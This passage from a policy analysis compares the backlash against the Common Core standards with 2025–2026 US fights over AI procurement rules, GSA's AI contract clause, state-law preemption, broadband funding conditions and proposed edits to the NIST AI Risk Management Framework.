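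An agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's tax questions must ask the vendor for a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency may also ask for the results of other tests, such as those that use pairs of political prompts. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, and check whether the answers are equally careful. If the vendor refuses to correct slanted answers, the agency can end the contract for default.

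The Biden administration had also used government purchasing to impose conditions on AI. Its rules also made agencies collect information from vendors, and testing with paired prompts closely resembles changing the name on a CV to see whether the score changes. Officials were now looking for a different kind of bias. The critics of Biden's conditions had found that the government's buying power could serve their own aims, so they kept using it but changed the conditions.

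M-26-04 is also less demanding than the language about "woke AI" suggests. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and the order required OMB to let vendors comply in different ways. A vendor with good paperwork may therefore comply without changing its model.

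The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date, but a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. An AI supplier may therefore have to prove one kind of fairness to this administration and a different kind to the next. States did not face this risk with the Common Core, because its text stayed the same while supporters and opponents argued about it.

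### The first drafts of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs large contracts through which many federal agencies buy goods and services, so a clause in its contracts can affect much of the government's supply chain. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GSA first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, then released an informal draft in March and an official request for comments in June.

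The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), combined protections for government data with much broader demands. Contractors would have to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, and the draft named DEI as an example of a dogma. They could use only American AI systems, with no foreign components. The government would receive a licence to use each system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request on the basis of its maker's policies. GSA could test systems with secret benchmarks.

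Under the draft, a contractor would also have to provide, on request, documentation consistent with the AI RMF, alongside documents about the Unbiased AI Principles. The draft thus used the framework to help enforce a clause that treated DEI as a dogma, while the same administration was revising the framework to remove its references to diversity. The AI RMF could serve this purpose because it is mainly a way of organising information about risks, which an agency can request whatever its politics.

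Suppliers objected to the draft's breadth. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of federal contractors, complained that the clause applied to "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. Suppliers whose products had built-in safety limits also worried about the bar on refusals. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so suppliers had recently seen relations between the government and an AI company break down.

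GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause. It made several concessions in the June draft, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protection for trade secrets, a limit on what a contractor would pay after termination, and written notice with a chance to correct a breach before GSA could end a contract for cause. GSA also narrowed the government's licence to the purposes in each contract and removed the bar on refusals.

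One requirement became stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would now have to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, rather than make commercial efforts to do so. The June draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it listed the ways a slant might enter a model, such as through the choice of training data or a developer's instructions. It also covered all GSA contracts that met its conditions, while the March draft had covered only one large programme.

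### What suppliers said about the June draft

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline. Most of the prominent objections concerned contractors' limited control over the models they use. Many federal contractors build products on language models developed by others, who may have no contract with the government and may not know that an agency is using their model.

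Under the June draft, a small company that built a chatbot for an agency on another company's model would have had to ensure that the model was politically neutral, although it had not chosen the training data and probably could not see it. It would also have had to get the developer to accept parts of the clause, and a large developer has little reason to change its standard terms for one small customer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control." It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refused to cooperate.

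The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, added that nobody could turn words like "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into a reliable technical specification. It also saw a contradiction in the draft, which required contractors to detect and reduce bias while its neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering a model's answers. GSA could keep its benchmarks secret until it took action against a contractor, so a company would not know what it had to pass. The trade group asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" and widely accepted public tests instead.

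A contractor that misjudged the requirement could face serious penalties. Under M-26-04, agencies are to treat the relevant terms as material to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly seeks payment while hiding its breach of a material term can owe three times the government's losses. Companies are used to that risk with terms they can check, such as a delivery's weight or an hourly rate, but they have much less idea how a court would decide whether a chatbot was neutral.

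Large technology companies had a separate objection about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia warned that the draft would shut these models out of federal work because their publishers have no relationship with the government and could not accept its terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). More than 230 companies had signed a July letter supporting open-weight models. Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government, went furthest and urged GSA to withdraw the clause. It argued that GSA had no authority to issue such a government-wide rule and that the clause conflicted with the Trump administration's own priorities.

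The objections did not follow party lines. Before the June draft appeared, three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, wrote to GSA's head about contractors' liability for their AI subcontractors, according to the Business Software Alliance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups signed a joint letter against the neutrality requirements. Companies mainly thought these requirements were impossible to measure, while the civil liberties groups feared officials would use them to punish views the officials disliked.

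Suppliers did not object to every kind of standard. ACT (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, asked GSA to replace some absolute terms with "a risk-based standard modeled on the NIST Risk Management Framework". That name usually refers to an older NIST guide to information security, so ACT may not have meant the AI RMF, but the two take a similar approach. Workday, which had adopted the AI RMF without any reward, is a member of the Business Software Alliance. We cannot infer from its membership what Workday itself thought of the clause, but its case fits the view that companies more readily accept a framework they can adapt than a guarantee they cannot give.

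### The October version

GSA issued a revised clause at the end of September and made it effective on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes changes on most of the disputed points:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Version effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When a contractor provides or uses AI under the contract | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | When the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature |
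| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles, with DEI named as a dogma | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them, with no mention of DEI | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of provider | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
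| Cost of removing a system after termination | Reasonable costs, without a limit | A limit set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension of a system | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The new wording mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building partisan judgments into a model. The small company with the chatbot must still make reasonable efforts to design and configure the system for factual answers, but it no longer has to guarantee another company's model. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it has no duties to pass on to the model's publisher, because the publisher never handles government data. On a $2 million order, the company would pay at most $500,000 towards removing the system after a termination for cause.

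Some changes went against suppliers. The Business Software Alliance wanted a broader exception for commercial products, but the October clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that use language models. The government also gained more freedom to suspend a system. It can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors may still have to provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request. GSA cannot remove the principles from federal purchasing altogether, because Trump's order still binds the agencies that use GSA's contracts.

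*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out what remains of the supply-chain duties. Contractors must use their best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors, and must tell the government about a material breach of the clause within 72 hours. They need not pass on the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose makers publish the data and code as well as the weights. Models with only open weights are not exempt, so Nvidia's side won only part of what it wanted.

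The comments probably caused many of these changes. Nvidia had written that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the subcontracting rules now work that way. At a July hearing, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, proposed a test for deciding which usage records the government should protect, and the new definition closely resembles it. GSA also credits the consultation, but it does not plan to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much was due to comments and how much to private meetings or the agency's own reconsideration.

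Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman responded to the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". Others were more cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version would do far less harm but could still let an official put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, saw improvements but still worried that parts of the clause would keep companies out of government work.

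Like the timber producers who opposed LEED, most suppliers sought to change the terms rather than abolish them. But the timber producers wanted their own wood to count, while most AI suppliers wanted relief from promises about other companies' products. Some suppliers also warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts.

### The vote against a moratorium on state laws

The closest parallel to the Common Core's federalism dispute is the dispute over whether states may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote this as a funding condition, partly because Senate rules restrict budget bills to budgetary matters. States would have had to pause their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new infrastructure money.

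State officials from both parties objected. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about its effect on state laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with more exceptions, then abandoned the deal and moved to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, the same margin by which it had condemned the history standards in 1995.

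The senators were less united than the tally suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The governors' letter is better evidence of a split among Republicans, since its signatories opposed something their party's leaders wanted. Many conservatives had attacked the Common Core as a federal intrusion on the states, and Republican governors now defended state regulation on the same principle.

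Three weeks later, the White House returned to the idea of a funding condition in its AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order against "woke AI". The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and limit funds if the rules might make the spending less effective. It also said that the government should not interfere with prudent state laws, but it offered no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one.

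### Broadband money and the December 2025 order

Trump signed an order with a more specific threat on 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued M-26-04. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes the order's objection to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The order required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. According to Telecompetitor, a telecommunications news site, these were to include laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.

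States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet connections. The condition covers "non-deployment" money, the funds left after states have paid to build networks. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish the terms, according to *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs.

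The department missed that deadline. On 6 March 2026 the head of its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) postponed the guidance to allow more time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) puts the amount at $21 billion. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, an undated post written before a late October comment deadline, reports that federal officials had approved every state's main broadband plan but were still deciding how states could spend the leftover money. By then, no state seems to have lost its share because of the condition, although the threat may already have discouraged some legislators from proposing AI laws.

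The sum is nearly five times the size of Race to the Top. Divided evenly among the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, it would come to about $375 million each, though actual shares vary widely. States also had more reason to count on this money than on a competitive grant. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports that 164 state legislators wrote to the Commerce Department in December 2025 to ask for the full amount their states had expected. The legislators argued that Congress had made non-deployment spending central to the programme.

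A state that lost its share could therefore make a stronger legal case than Louisiana made against the Common Core. It could argue that the government was threatening to withhold money Congress had already set aside for it, and that Congress had never made the money depend on AI laws. The government could reply that AI services rely on fast networks, so the condition relates to the purpose of the fund. The order anticipates this dispute by requiring the department to explain how differing state AI rules affect the programme. It also applies the condition only to the extent federal law allows, which may be small.

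Race to the Top rewarded states for adopting a policy, while the BEAD condition rewards them for not having one, so different people are likely to fight it. In 2010 governors could present the Common Core as their own achievement and collect money for it. A governor who drops an AI law receives money but gives up some power, which may explain why governors protested so early this time. Households would notice little. Parents could see unfamiliar Common Core homework, but few people will miss a state AI law that their legislature never passed. They might notice if their state lost money for a broadband project, and they could blame the federal government for the condition or the state for its law.

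The condition could also affect how states use the AI RMF. The order criticises Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, whose original version required companies to follow the AI RMF or a similar standard. A state could lose federal money over a law that relied on a federal agency's framework. California's and New York's disclosure duties might also be at risk if the department decides that they compel speech. Texas's safe harbour seems less exposed because it does not require companies to use a framework. If the threat of losing federal money sways states, they may prefer safe harbours to duties, and the AI RMF could spread in its weaker legal forms.

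### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after the White House had abandoned an earlier signing. The order asks developers of the most advanced AI models to voluntarily submit them for government review before release. It explicitly bars licensing, so developers do not need the government's permission to release a model.

That bar addresses business groups' old fear that officials will gradually turn a voluntary process into regulation. But a later president could replace the executive order, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless of the order.

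Other critics think the order is too weak. Developers can decline a review, and those whose models most need one may be the most likely to decline. Coverage is also incomplete. Will reports that White House officials said in August that they would review only closed models for security risks for now. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a review before release would be especially useful for open models. But requiring one might discourage the small developers and researchers who depend on open models.

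Developers can refuse voluntary review with few consequences, so they have little reason to organise against the order. People who want the review to be compulsory are more likely to oppose it. Most Americans tell pollsters that the government has done too little to regulate AI, and a serious accident involving an unreviewed model would strengthen the case for compulsory review.

### How much of this opposition was backlash

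The campaign against Biden's order is the clearest case of backlash. The order was in force, the Republican platform promised to repeal it, and a new president did so. But the order was a broad package, and the AI RMF was only one part of it. Many of the minimum practices for agencies survived the repeal. The repeal also didn't require a mass movement, since AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election and the president could revoke the order with his signature. The episode is therefore more like the opposition led by organised elites that Benjamin Bishin and colleagues studied than like parents filling school board meetings.

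The fight over the GSA clause belongs in a different category, because nearly all the recorded objections came while GSA was still drafting, and most commenters asked for changes. By the standard used for the Common Core, this was ordinary rulemaking, though some of the letters were angry. It also shows why timing matters, since GSA's suppliers saw two drafts and got many of their changes before the clause took effect. The Common Core's critics mostly found out about the standards after their states had adopted them, when they could win only through repeal.

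The senators who voted down the moratorium were also stopping a proposal, so their vote does not count as backlash. The December order is harder to classify. Its broadband condition is formally in force, so opposition to it would count as backlash, but the legislators who wrote the letter mainly asked for money and guidance. A lawsuit by a state that had lost its share, or a campaign in Congress to repeal the condition, would be much better evidence.

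News coverage makes the conflict look larger than it was. Three weeks after GSA published the June draft, it had received six formal comments, according to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), although more were likely to follow a public hearing. The final total was more than 75, compared with roughly 10,000 comments on the draft Common Core and the 7,000 that West Virginia received about its science standards. Reporters quoted the strongest letters, such as Palantir's demand for withdrawal. The response from PSC (2026), a contractors' association, was milder. It welcomed several of the June changes and asked for clearer terms and a phased introduction.

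Law firms' alerts have a similar bias. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* called the first draft one of the most consequential changes in federal AI purchasing so far. That may be true, but law firms write such alerts partly to attract clients, and a company is more likely to hire a lawyer if it thinks a clause is dangerous.

The small number of comments can also understate suppliers' opposition. The Business Software Alliance alone speaks for more than 40 companies, and a supplier may not want to criticise its largest customer in public. Private lobbying leaves few records, and companies that stop bidding may leave none. Counting comments is therefore better for comparing public anger than for measuring how much suppliers dislike a condition.

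The GSA clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks by early December 2026. GSA planned to add it to its largest contract programme in November, and a formal rulemaking with another round of comments is still to come. Suppliers have had little time to learn how officials will judge "reasonable efforts" and what they will treat as "unsolicited ideological content". If an agency ends a contract on those grounds, the supplier will have a specific loss to take to court or to Congress.

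## Text comparisons: what survived of the standards

A state can repeal a standard but keep most of its text, or an agency can rewrite one without repealing it. Comparing the text from before and after the opposition helps distinguish these cases. Research groups compared states' revised versions of the Common Core in 2017 and 2018, and some states have rewritten theirs again since. NIST has not finished revising the AI RMF, so the best available test is to find the passages in version 1.0 that the White House wants removed and assess how much of the framework depends on them.

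### What states had changed by 2017

The research firm Abt Associates counted the changes for the Massachusetts education office, and Sparks (2017) reports the totals in *Clarifying Common Core*. Of the 45 states and the District of Columbia, eight had repealed or withdrawn the standards, 21 had revised them or were doing so, and 17 had left them unchanged.

Abt also looked closely at nine of the revising states, including California, Florida and Ohio, and found that they had left more than three-quarters of the standards unchanged. Nearly 70% of the changes only clarified wording or format, 25% added a standard or a concept, and 6% deleted a standard. At those rates, a state that began with 200 English standards and altered 23% of them, the share Abt found for English, would have made 46 changes. About 32 would only have clarified wording or format, and about three would have been deletions.

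These nine states all chose to revise the standards, so the figures cannot be applied to the eight that repealed them. Those eight probably changed the standards more, since their politicians had promised voters something different. Danilova (2017), in *Common Core used widely, despite continuing debate*, attributes the repeals largely to pressure from people who thought the Common Core infringed on local control. In Oklahoma, Governor Mary Fallin signed the repeal less than six months after defending the standards in a speech.

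### Why counts of repeals differ

The lowest published count of repeals is three. Brookings' *Reading and math in the Common Core era* counts only Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina, which had rescinded their adoption. Jochim and Lavery listed five states by May 2015 because they included any state that had moved to replace the standards. Abt's more recent count of eight includes withdrawals as well as repeals. Any count made today would be higher because Florida, which Abt classed as a revising state, dropped the standards in 2020.

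The counts also differ because legal repeal does not show how much of the text changed. A state may repeal the Common Core and then adopt something similar, or keep the standards in law and rewrite them heavily. The non-profit Achieve put Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina in the same group of 24 "revised" states as California, which had made only modest edits.

### Two reviews by supporters of the Common Core

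Achieve's *Strong Standards*, published in November 2017, rated the English standards of those 24 states on seven elements, such as phonics, vocabulary and the use of evidence from a text. Twenty of the states had kept all seven. The maths results were more mixed. Education Week reported that five states lacked elements Achieve considered necessary and 12 did not emphasise mathematical modelling in high school. Oklahoma and Pennsylvania had the most gaps.

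Achieve had helped create what it was judging. From 2005 it ran a network of 35 states that tried to match their standards to the demands of college and work, and it says the results were a key part of the foundation for the Common Core. Education Week also points out that Achieve took most of its criteria from the Common Core and did not compare the old and new texts directly. An Oklahoma official replied that a state that had repealed the standards would naturally score differently on measures based on them.

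The Thomas B. Fordham Institute reached a harsher verdict a year later. Its reviewers found most of the changed standards "substantially weaker" (Iasevoli, 2018, *Do States Weaken Their Standards By 'Un-Adopting' the Common Core?*). They gave the Common Core nine out of ten in both subjects. Of the 14 other sets of English standards they reviewed, seven scored seven or eight, and the rest scored lower. Fordham had long supported the Common Core and had been Achieve's partner in earlier work on college readiness, so its review was not an independent check on Achieve's bias.

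The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Achieve covered 24 revised sets of standards, whereas Fordham picked the states that had changed the Common Core most, plus some that had never adopted it. Fordham also judged quality, which is a poor measure of how much of the Common Core survived. Texas, for example, never adopted it, but its maths standards also earned nine out of ten.

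Both groups noticed that some states' English standards had dropped the Common Core's guidance on how difficult pupils' reading should be at each stage. New York and South Carolina, for example, still expected pupils to read "grade-level" texts but no longer described what such texts were like, so a school could meet the expectation with much easier books. This change could affect every English lesson, but it would barely show up in a count of altered standards.

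### South Dakota from 2010 to 2026

South Dakota adopted the Common Core in 2010 after losing in the first round of Race to the Top. In 2015 two parents sued the governor over the adoption and lost. In 2017 legislators proposed replacing the standards with ones from Massachusetts, but a Senate committee rejected the bill. The state board of education approved new "South Dakota State Standards" in March 2018, and officials announced that these had replaced the Common Core.

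The Argus Leader, a local newspaper, compared the old and new standards. According to the Associated Press (2018), between 60% and 65% of the new standards in each subject were identical to the old ones, and nearly 75% overall were identical or nearly identical. The remaining quarter or so were new or substantially different. Nicole Osmundson, a parent who had joined the review because she was sceptical of the Common Core, said that any standards that stayed the same did so because they were good.

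The newspaper measured what share of the new document came from the old one. Durability depends on what share of the old document survived in the new one. If the state had deleted half of the Common Core and copied the rest exactly, the newspaper's figure would have been 100 percent. The Associated Press does not report how much of the Common Core was deleted.

Renaming the maths standards kept them in place for only eight years. *Education board strips Common Core math in favor of ‘simplified’ standards* (Huber, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously on 4 May 2026 to replace them. The state's education secretary, Joe Graves, called the existing text unnecessarily complex. For the replacement, his department drew on other states' standards and on the Archimedes Standards, a model text from the National Association of Scholars, a conservative group that wants states to abandon Common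 Core maths.

The 2026 changes went much further than those of 2018. The Hechinger Report's *Fight Over Math Standards Emerges in South Dakota* describes a draft of 36 pages, less than half the length of the 2018 text. The draft covered scientific notation for eighth-graders in 10 words instead of 53. Such shortening can remove requirements, as the Archimedes Standards show. The Common Core requires fourth-graders to explain, with diagrams, why two fractions are equal, whereas the Archimedes Standards require them only to find equal fractions and simplify them. The education department accepted more than 50 changes to its original proposal before the board voted. Nobody seems to have published a line-by-line comparison of the final version with the Common Core.

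Many teachers nationally had turned against the Common Core by 2014, but in South Dakota maths teachers later led the defence of the text copied from it. Of 44 comments in a state survey on the draft revision, 40 were critical. The education department and an organised national group pushed for the change, and they won through a review that the state holds every seven years. Federal incentives had ended more than a decade earlier, so they could hardly have been the main grievance.

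South Dakota's English standards have also changed again. Instructure, an education software company, lists a 2025 edition, so the state standards the newspaper examined are no longer current in either subject.

### Where the content remained in 2025

*The 74*, an American education news site, reported in August 2025 that dozens of states still used the Common Core's maths standards, some of them under other names. The article, which Piedmont Exedra republished as *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures*, relies on maths specialists for that claim and gives no exact count. Several of the specialists quoted had worked with the standards and admired them. The Gates Foundation, which spent heavily on the Common Core, also helps fund *The 74*. The general picture is still believable because it fits what Abt and Achieve found in 2017.

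Wisconsin kept the standards largely intact despite a review that gave it a chance to drop them. Louisiana, whose governor once sued over the Common Core, changed a reported 21% of its maths standards in 2016 and kept the rest. Arlene Crum, formerly Washington state's director of maths, urged officials there to stay with the Common Core, partly because she did not want "the rug suddenly pulled out" from under districts that had spent ten years matching their teaching materials to it.

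This investment helps to explain why so much of the text lasted. Opposing the standards was easy when schools had barely begun to use them, but after ten years, changing the text meant buying new textbooks and doing more training. The same could happen with the AI RMF. A company that has built its policies, vendor questionnaires and staff training around the four functions would have to pay to reorganise them, whatever it thought of the framework's politics.

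The investment will not protect the text everywhere. Jonathan Gregg, the Hillsdale College professor who wrote the Archimedes Standards, told The Hechinger Report that he was advising Louisiana on its current maths review. He expected his work to have some influence there, though probably less direct than in South Dakota.

### The lost tests and the lost incentive

The shared tests lasted much less well than the standards. Gewertz (2019), in *Only 16 States Still Share Common-Core Tests, Survey Finds*, gives the number of states that used or planned to use one of the two federally funded tests:

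| Date | States |
|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 45 |
| 2014, a year before the tests were ready | About half of the states |
| 2016 | 21 |
| 2018–19 | 16 |

By 2018–19 about two-thirds of the original group of states had left the two shared testing programs, but only eight of the 46 adopters had repealed the standards by 2017. Most of the remaining states used the Smarter Balanced test, which California was still giving in 2025. Gewertz attributes the departures mainly to the tests' length and cost, and partly to anger about federal involvement. A test is easier to drop than a set of standards because a state pays for it every year and has to renew the contract. A politician who cancels a test also gives voters a change they will notice, because pupils sit the test and parents see the scores.

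Without the tests, the standards were less useful for comparing states. The revised standards kept most of the Common Core's content, but Achieve found that states had renumbered and reordered them, which made it harder for teachers to share materials even where the content had hardly changed.

The opponents' most lasting victory was ending the federal incentives for states to adopt the standards. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in December 2015, forbids the education secretary to "influence, incentivize, or coerce" states into adopting the Common Core. The ban also covers any other standards shared by a significant number of states, and tests tied to them. It therefore rules out another Race to the Top for standards or another set of waivers like those of 2011.

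The act still required every state to have challenging standards that matched the entry requirements of its public colleges, and to test pupils against them. A legislature that repealed the Common Core therefore needed a replacement, and editing the existing text was usually the quickest way to get one. An AI framework has less of this protection, because if a state removes the AI RMF from its law, as Colorado's working group proposed, companies there may not need a replacement.

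### Survival of the text and effects on pupils

Standards can last for years without improving what pupils learn. Average national maths scores have fallen since 2009, by three points in fourth grade and nine in eighth grade. Critics of the Common Core cite this decline, but it is weak evidence about the standards because the period includes the pandemic and many other changes. Louisiana kept most of the Common Core's maths text, and its fourth-graders gained six points between 2022 and 2024.

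Better studies compare states. Mengli Song, Rui Yang and Michael Garet compared states where the new standards were a large change with states whose earlier standards were already demanding. They found small negative effects on fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade maths. Joshua Bleiberg compared states that introduced the standards earlier with those that introduced them later, and found a small gain in maths but little benefit for poorer pupils. The two studies found effects in opposite directions, but neither suggests that the Common Core changed achievement much. Its text probably lasted because schools had organised themselves around it, rather than because anyone had proved that it worked.

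### What the White House wants removed from the AI RMF

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST still listed the revised version as in progress and still offered version 1.0 for download. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note for NIST's critical infrastructure profile, presents the framework as NIST's existing means of promoting trustworthy AI.

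The executive summary of version 1.0 mentions risks to the environment and the planet, lists sustainability among the core concepts of responsible AI, and says that AI should be equitable, but it does not mention misinformation or climate change by name. NIST therefore has to decide how far the instruction applies beyond the exact terms.

The main part of the framework has 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome for an organisation to reach. Four of them are the most exposed:

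| Subcategory | What it asks for | What would be lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions about risk | Advice on who takes part |
| Map 1.2 | People with varied skills and demographic backgrounds help to establish what a system is for | Little, if NIST cuts only the demographic part |
| Measure 2.12 | The organisation assesses the environmental impact of training and running its models | The main outcome on this subject |
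| Measure 2.11 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias and records the results | The direct request to test for unfair treatment |

The heading above Govern 3.1 also refers to DEI. Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.12 are the clearest targets, and they make up about 4% of the subcategories, or just under 6% with Measure 2.11. The four functions do not depend on any of these subcategories, so an organisation could still assign responsibility, describe a system's purpose, test it and respond to failures.

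But a small percentage can include something important, as the English reading guidance did. If NIST treated fairness as part of DEI and deleted Measure 2.11, an employer could follow the framework without checking whether its CV-ranking tool scored women below equally qualified men. Discrimination law would still apply, but the framework would have lost its clearest prompt to check. A careful employer might still find the problem, because Version 1.0's discussion of accuracy also suggests that organisations may break down their results for different parts of the data.

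NIST has a good reason to keep some version of the fairness test. The Trump administration's own purchasing rules call for vendors to check for political slant, which requires similar methods. NIST could keep the instruction to evaluate bias while removing the language about equity.

The companion profile for generative AI is more exposed to revision than the framework. Its 12 risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation. The Action Plan did not name the profile, so NIST could leave it alone or treat it as part of the framework. Texas's safe harbour refers to the most recent version of the profile, so if NIST edited it, companies there would have to follow the new version or use another recognised framework, even though no Texan legislator had voted on the changes.

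The Action Plan's instruction fits the definition of backlash, because a new administration set out to reverse part of a published standard. But it is a narrow example, because the plan left the framework in place and none of the three subjects it named is central to how the framework works.

### New names at NIST

The administration has also renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST to study and test advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes Lutnick's complaint that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He also said the centre would evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure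 they remained secure.

Much of the institute's work continued. The centre stayed inside NIST and became the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST slides (2025). A task force the institute had created to test AI for national security risks kept its name and grew. NIST reports that it included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

A year later, on 29 May 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which more than 280 organisations had joined, was now the NIST AI Consortium, with more emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment. One of the six task groups is still working with a research agency that serves US intelligence on ways to deal with misinformation from language models. Another, on chemical and biological security, was revived from the old consortium. The administration objected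 to references to misinformation in the AI RMF, but evidently not to all research on the subject.

The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. NIST began changing its web pages but kept the name of its AI RMF team. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), retitled the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Newer documents use the new term, including a November draft from NIST (2026) about attacks on "SI systems".

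The revised framework could therefore have a new name as well as new text. When states renamed the Common Core, they removed a label that many Republicans associated with President Obama. Calling the framework an "SI" document would instead add a label associated with President Trump. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. This dispute could lead voters to associate the framework with a party, even if they know nothing about its contents.

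### Who controls the text

Many states dropped the Common Core's name but kept its content, so counting official mentions of the name would make the standards look weaker than they are. The same method would miss any change to the AI RMF, because NIST has so far kept the framework's name while starting to edit its content.

The difference comes partly from who controls each document. Every state that adopted the Common Core had its own legal copy, and the two associations that published the original never issued a second edition. Opponents had to win separately in each state, and a win in Oklahoma did not change the text in Wisconsin. NIST alone publishes the AI RMF, and it answers to the president, so opponents who persuade one administration can get the official version changed for the whole country.

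A later president could reverse the edits just as easily. Companies can keep using version 1.0 because NIST cannot recall it, and the White House does not control ISO/IEC 42001. But laws and contracts that refer to the latest version will change automatically when NIST revises it. A legislature that wants a stable rule could name version 1.0, though it would then have to amend the law to adopt any improvements.

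When NIST publishes the revision, anyone will be able to repeat the Argus Leader's comparison with the 72 subcategories. They should also count deletions and separately read whatever replaces Measure 2.11, because a high percentage of identical text could hide the loss of the fairness test.
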